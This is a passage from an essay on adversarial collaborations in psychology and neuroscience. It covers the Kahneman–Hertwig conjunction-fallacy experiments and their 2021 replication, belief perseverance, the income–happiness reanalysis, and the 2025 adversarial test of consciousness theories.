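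When Hertwig and colleagues asked 76 German speakers to estimate the size of each group instead of picking the largest, only 17% broke the conjunction rule. This suggests that the form of the answer matters a lot even when the meaning of "and" is clear. But everyone in these studies saw the single feature and the combination together, which Kahneman had always thought helps people notice the rule.

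In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson asked people to place bets and reminded them that a combined bet paid only if both events happened. Many people still put money on the combination when they could have bet on one of its parts. Hertwig and colleagues objected that we can't tell how much the reminder helped because there was no comparison group without it.

The most direct challenge came from Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*. They ran two experiments with Hertwig's own procedure for checking how people understood "and", and reported results that "overtly contradict" his data and claims. Lu (2015), in *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, summarises their theoretical objections. One is that a word can mean different things in different sentences without being ambiguous in any one of them. Another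 is that the conjunction rule often applies even when "and" means more than the logical operator. "He turned on the switch and the motor started" suggests a cause, but both things still have to happen for the sentence to be true. This is a good answer to the causal readings that Hertwig and colleagues also discussed, but not to a union reading, under which the higher estimate is correct.

A later overview, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, concludes that misunderstandings somewhat inflated the original error rates, but that no method of preventing or checking for them has eliminated the error. This makes ambiguity unlikely to explain conjunction errors in general. Most of the evidence, however, comes from people who compared options side by side, often by probability, so another test of "and are" was needed to determine whether ambiguity explains the between-subjects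 effect with frequencies.

### The 2021 replication

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, ran that test with 1,032 people recruited online in the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Each person judged one target item for Linda and one for James, without fillers, and each group had over 250 people.

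| Target item | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Likely target (feminists / artists) | 58.43 | 36.20 |
| Unlikely target (bank tellers / Republicans) | 9.87 | 18.38 |
| "and" | 18.80 | 15.19 |
| "and are" | 19.55 | 15.55 |

For Linda, both phrases produced a clear conjunction effect. The estimates for "and" and "and are" differed by less than one person in 100, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 5. In Experiment 2 the difference had been 8.6.

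This counts against Hertwig's explanation of Experiment 2. If "and" had raised the estimates because some people read it as a union, "and are" should have lowered them, but it did not. Hertwig could argue that some people read "and are" as a union too, since Chandrashekar and colleagues did not ask participants how they read it. But he had proposed the phrase because it made that reading unlikely, and his argument would require about as many people to have misread "and are" as misread "and".

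The result also contradicts the explanation Kahneman added after Experiment 2. He had argued that people who see one item alone read it carefully enough to notice the restriction in "and are". These participants saw one item alone, and the effect still appeared. The result does support the prediction he made before Experiment 1.

Chandrashekar and colleagues count Linda as a successful replication because they compared their results with an average across all three original experiments. Their design was closest to Experiment 2, though, and they got the opposite result for "and are".

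There was again no conjunction effect for James, and both phrases averaged slightly less than "Republicans". Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James seemed less typical of an artist than Linda did of a feminist, and note earlier findings that the effect is more likely when one part of the description seems probable and the other improbable. That may explain why James and Linda differed in 2021, but not why the estimate for "Republicans and artists" fell from 42.7 in Experiment 2 to 15.19, when the estimate for "Republicans" hardly changed and the one for "artists" fell by only about 9. The James result in Experiment 2, which had looked like the best sign of union readings, did not recur.

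Either man might defend his view by pointing to differences between the studies. The 2021 participants averaged 39 years old and answered online, two decades after the Ohio State undergraduates in Experiment 2. They may have been hurried or distracted, and Kahneman had predicted that mental load would bring the effect back, but nobody measured their attention, so this is only a guess. Hertwig could point out that the average for "and are" barely changed, from 21.8 to 19.55. The effect appeared mainly because the average for "bank tellers" fell by more than half, from 21.4 to 9.87. He had attributed the same pattern in Experiment 3 to the fillers, but the 2021 study had none.

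The participants' other answers are a reason not to read too much into small differences. Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked, without giving a character sketch, what percentage of Americans fit the target items. On average, participants estimated that bank tellers made up about 21% of women, 10% of men and 9% of people overall. Those figures can't all be right, since the overall percentage has to lie between the other two. The estimates for people overall even showed a small conjunction effect, 11.0% for "bank tellers and feminists" against 8.6% for "bank tellers", although participants had no description of Linda to compare with a typical feminist.

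## Why the rivals rarely changed their minds

In 2001, Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of conjunction effects with frequencies. Kahneman conceded that the experiments had found conditions in which people override the representativeness heuristic, and that there might be more to discover. Yet Mellers and colleagues wrote that they "did not agree when they began the collaboration, nor do they agree now". They proposed judging such a project by whether it produced surprising results, useful discussions and new hypotheses to test.

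Hertwig's concession was the larger one, because he now needed something besides ambiguity to explain Experiments 1 and 3. Kahneman and Tversky had always said that strong enough cues could prevent conjunction errors, so one more cue did little harm to their theory. Kahneman and Hertwig both kept their views of what people normally do. As Kahneman put it, he expected conjunction errors unless something prevented them, and Hertwig expected none with frequencies unless something caused them. Kahneman wrote that Experiments 1 and 3 had "conclusively rejected" Hertwig's hypothesis. Hertwig thought it was too early to rule out ambiguity even in those experiments, and he was still defending that explanation in 2008.

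By 2022 Kahneman had come to expect that rivals would usually keep their positions. He said in his lecture that, to a good first approximation, "people simply don't change their minds about anything ...".

### Explaining a result after seeing it

Kahneman's doubts went back to the early 1980s, when he and Anne Treisman were studying a visual effect involving apparent motion. Most of their experiments worked, but they disagreed about the role of attention. In February they received an invitation to a conference in November. Kahneman suggested they take two consecutive slots and use the months before the conference to find out which of them was right.

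Kahneman designed an experiment, and Treisman agreed that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He got that result, but within minutes she had a plausible explanation of why it fitted her view after all. He designed another experiment, and the same thing happened. Eventually Treisman lost patience and designed a test of his theory. The result came out as she had predicted, but Kahneman wouldn't accept it either. They gave two good talks in November by avoiding the disagreement, and took another eight years to publish the work.

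Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit" because people seemed suddenly cleverer after an unwelcome result. In his account, people reason forward from their theory to a prediction before an experiment. To see how the theory could survive the opposite result, they would have to think of an extra assumption, which is hard to find if the test is a good one. The rival's theory leads to that result easily, so they agree that it would count against them. Once they know the result, they only need to alter their theory slightly to explain it. They don't feel that they are breaking a promise, because they now think they were wrong to agree that the experiment proved anything.

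Kahneman's explanation of Experiment 2 fits this description. He already believed that careful thinking prevents conjunction errors, but he did not foresee that removing the filler items might encourage such thinking. He thought of this easily once he saw the result. An explanation found this way can still be right, but this one fared badly in the 2021 replication.

In the lecture, Kahneman offers no experiment on the 15 points, only his experience and an argument. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which he wrote with Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies expert intuition, contains some related evidence. It describes Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and spends two minutes writing down why. The method relies on a 1989 finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain.

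Rivals could do the same before a joint experiment. Each would assume that the experiment had produced the unwelcome result and write down every excuse they could think of. They could then change the design to rule out the best excuses. The 2001 protocol calls for rivals to say in advance how they would interpret results they don't expect, but it includes no technique for doing this well.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

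Besides making clever excuses, people keep beliefs after losing the evidence for them, which psychologists call belief perseverance. The Stanford psychologist Lee Ross studied this with tasks such as guessing which suicide notes were genuine. People who were told they had guessed well rated themselves as much more empathetic than people who were told they had guessed badly. After the researchers explained that there had been a mix-up and the feedback meant nothing, the two groups' views of themselves still differed.

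Kahneman concluded that people usually accept the reasons for a belief because they already hold it, though they think the reasons came first. He said that people's political and religious beliefs come mainly from those they love and trust.

Scientists are in a somewhat different position from Ross's participants, who had learned that their new evidence was worthless. A researcher whose prediction fails usually has other evidence for the theory, so it may be sensible to keep the theory.

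Kahneman's failure to change his mind is harder to excuse. He had devoted a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to behavioural priming, in which a slight prompt is supposed to change what people do. In the best-known study, by John Bargh, people who had been made to think about old age walked more slowly. Kahneman argued at the time that people had to accept such a large body of published results. When much of that research was discredited, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not think of one important opinion he had changed as a result. Losing that evidence should have made him less sure of any opinion that rested on it, so perhaps the studies had never supported his opinions much, although they had seemed important to him.

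When Kahneman looked for positions he would never give up, he found that many were matters of taste. He liked simple, natural situations and between-subjects designs, and admitted that he didn't take results from other methods very seriously. He also preferred Gestalt psychology, which emphasises organised wholes, to theories built from flow charts and mathematical models. He told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Daniel Kahneman*, that he had held this preference since he was 18 and that it was no better than the opposite one.

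Kahneman trusted between-subjects designs far more than Hertwig did, who in 2001 called them "strange animals" that can lead to absurd inferences. Both men had agreed to use these designs, but the same result could reasonably change one man's views more than the other's.

Kahneman also told Walker that he was sometimes hard to refute "because I'm fairly vague", whereas Treisman had preferred to take extreme positions and defend them. Gigerenzer had made vagueness one of his main complaints about heuristics in 1996. Vagueness is also a less psychological reason why minds don't change, because few experiments can count strongly against a theory that allows many outcomes.

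### Why Kahneman still recommended the method

A joint study can be useful even if neither rival concedes. Kahneman thought the main scientific benefit came when the rivals chose the experiments. Theorists working alone tend to pick tests they expect their theory to pass, often without realising it, but a rival pushes for tests the theory might fail.

Some independent evidence supports this. According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, a 2022 analysis found that which theory of consciousness a study would support could be predicted from its design alone. One participant in the survey by Isch and colleagues became "more skeptical about the literature" after seeing how many experiments seemed designed to support an argument. Arbiters in the same survey said they could see the choices each team would have made without an opponent, and that those choices would have led to confident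 but contradictory conclusions.

Kahneman said that all three of his experimental collaborations up to then had ended in "messy and incoherent results", with wrong predictions on both sides. This disappointed him at first, but he later thought it might be the best outcome when neither side is likely to concede, because each learns where its theory is weak.

One of the three collaborations, with a group of British economists, tested whether buyers feel the money they spend as a loss. Someone might pay at most $4 for a mug but, if they already owned it, refuse to sell it for less than $8. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, which makes the owner reluctant to give up the mug. Loss aversion should also lower the buyer's offer, and by more if paying feels like a loss than if it only feels like giving up something else the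 money could have bought. Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues (2005), in *Testing competing models of loss aversion*, found results "broadly consistent" with the view that people treat the money they spend as a loss. That is a more definite answer than Kahneman's later description suggests.

Kahneman found the work with Klein the most satisfying, although it involved no new experiment. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, and Kahneman had spent his career on errors of intuition. They agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to learn and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting largely meets these conditions, but predicting the price of individual stocks does not. They also agreed that feeling confident is a poor guide to being right.

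Kahneman and Klein's attitudes did not change. They called their sharpest differences "emotional rather than intellectual", and admitted at the end that Kahneman was still fascinated by errors and Klein still recoiled at the word "bias". After Kahneman's death in March 2024, Klein recalled in *Conversations With Kahneman* that they had soon stopped trying to persuade each other. He considered their subtitle, *A Failure to Disagree*, "somewhat misleading because we disagreed all the time". They had also become close friends. They evidently agreed on a list of conditions while still disliking each other's favourite examples, so whether they "changed their minds" depends on what we count as a change.

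Kahneman reported that his collaborations generally left the rivals on friendlier terms, and he and Hertwig stayed cordial. He also thought that onlookers can learn from evidence that the rivals resist. His best example was priming, where he said the researchers never conceded but everyone now knows that a graduate student would be unwise to bet a career on it. That change in opinion came from failed replications, not from an adversarial collaboration.

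### What 29 participants reported

Isch and colleagues provide the only broad check on these impressions. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, representing 13 projects. Three of the respondents had been arbiters and most of the rest had been adversaries. The researchers asked whether "either of you" had shifted their beliefs by the end. They classified about 34% of the answers (roughly 10 people) as reporting a change, 24% (roughly 7) as reporting none, and 41% (roughly 12) as complicated.

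The 34% may not be evidence against Kahneman, because the question covered both sides and a participant could answer yes if the opponent had moved. Participants who reported a change said that both sides had shifted about equally or that the opponent had come closer to them. Five complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent more.

If everyone judged the results impartially, we would expect at least a few people to say that the results went against their theory. Isch and colleagues point out that people whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer. They also suggest motivated reasoning as an explanation, and they know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

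The survey has other limits. Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, and the abandoned projects may have involved the most stubborn people. Participants described their own beliefs, in some cases probably years later, and nobody had measured those beliefs before and after the collaboration. The list of projects also included the three experimental ones that Kahneman described in his lecture. Since the answers were confidential, we can't tell how much the survey draws on the same experiences as his claim.

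### When keeping a belief is reasonable

An arbiter of several projects told Isch and colleagues that nobody had entirely changed their mind, "but the results so far have not warranted that". Both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. This explanation differs from Kahneman's, and simple arithmetic shows why it has to be taken seriously.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds someone gives to one theory over another:

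new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one theory than under the other. Suppose that Kahneman gives his theory odds of 9 to 1, and Hertwig gives it odds of 1 to 9. The first experiment produces a result four times more probable if Kahneman is right. Kahneman's odds should rise to 36 to 1, and Hertwig's should rise to 4 to 9, which raises his probability that Kahneman is right from 10% to about 31%. The second experiment then produces a result four times more probable if Hertwig is right. Both men's odds should return to their starting values.

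The numbers are invented, but Experiments 1 and 2 did point in opposite directions. Two reasonable people could have disagreed about as much at the end of the project as at the start, so the rivals' continued disagreement is weak evidence that they were stubborn.

The experiments with Treisman are better evidence, because she and Kahneman each accepted a test and rejected it only after seeing the result. Even then, one of them may have found a real flaw in a test, and only a further experiment could show whether the flaw was real.

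### Money and happiness

Kahneman's last adversarial collaboration may be a counterexample to his claim. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that average happiness rises with income only up to a threshold, at or below $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that happiness kept rising past that point. Kahneman, by then well into his 80s, proposed that they work together, with Mellers again as arbiter. The three published the result in 2023.

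They reanalysed Killingsworth's data. According to Sunstein, in *The Nobel Winner Who Liked to Collaborate With His Adversaries*, they found that happiness levelled off at an income of around $100,000 only among the least happy 15% of people. For most people it continued to rise. Sunstein, who wrote a book with Kahneman, concluded that both sides had been partly right.

Kahneman had therefore published a finding that contradicted one of his most influential papers. This concession was easier than most because both sides accepted the same data and disagreed about the shape of a curve, so neither had to give up a general theory or a favourite method. Kahneman also kept part of his original result, since the plateau was real for one group, and Killingsworth had to accept that he had missed it.

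Kahneman told Walker that he was known for changing his mind, but about "small things". If the income finding counts as small, it's hard to see what evidence could contradict his claim, because any belief that someone gives up could be called small afterwards. It is more useful to claim only that people will revise a particular finding more readily than the theories and tastes that led them to look for it.

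Kahneman also described giving up a larger view, that happiness researchers should measure emotional experience and that people's opinions of their lives were less important. He abandoned it when he decided that people mostly want to be satisfied with their lives and have a good story to tell about them. No rival's experiment forced this change, and when Walker asked how his views had changed, he replied that they "haven't changed all that much".

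### The forecast about consciousness

In the 2022 lecture, Kahneman also predicted that the theorists in five adversarial collaborations about consciousness would break their promise to take seriously any results that challenged them. The collaborations required this promise and had neutral laboratories collect the data. The Templeton Foundation was spending $20 million on them.

The first major results appeared in *Nature* three years later. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures. Integrated information theory explains consciousness by how the parts of a network influence one another, and its supporters locate it mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory explains it by the broadcasting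 of information across the brain, with a large role for the prefrontal cortex at the front. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure.

Each theory failed an important test. Integrated information theory predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The first burst occurred, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of both bursts.

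Supporters of integrated information theory acknowledged in print that their synchrony prediction had failed, but they still thought the results as a whole supported their theory. They suggested that they might have named the wrong frequency range, or that too few electrodes had been in the right place. The complaint about electrodes has some merit, since Ferrante and colleagues had 12 in the relevant visual areas and 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theorists also objected that the analysis had loosened the planned rule for choosing electrodes, but this objection is weaker because the stricter selection gave similar results.

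*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* stressed that several analyses had confirmed key predictions of workspace theory, including the burst of activity after a picture appears. This is true, but the most serious failure was the absence of the predicted burst when the picture disappears.

Kahneman was right that neither camp would give up its theory. They may not have broken their promise, though, because they had promised only to take unwelcome results seriously, and admitting a failed prediction is one way to do that. They also had a respectable reason to keep their theories. A theory of consciousness yields predictions about electrodes only when combined with further assumptions about the brain, and any of these could be wrong. As Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) points out, the experiment tested ideas about where and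 when the brain produces consciousness, not the core of either theory. The suggestion about electrodes can also be tested, and researchers are already running related experiments in animals.

Outsiders disagreed about what the project had achieved. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times (2025) that the best hope for such a collaboration is that "other people may change their minds". Hakwan Lau, who has a rival theory and had reviewed the paper unfavourably, did not think the challenges had "done anything to the theories". After the team announced its first results in 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Kahneman's observation about friendlier relations may hold for collaborators but not for everyone watching.

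A later consciousness project is trying to weigh evidence more explicitly. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of its experiments, for which the theorists registered their predictions in advance. The researchers will use Bayesian methods to compare how well each theory predicted the results. The theorists can still dispute the calculation's assumptions, but they will have to specify which ones they dispute.
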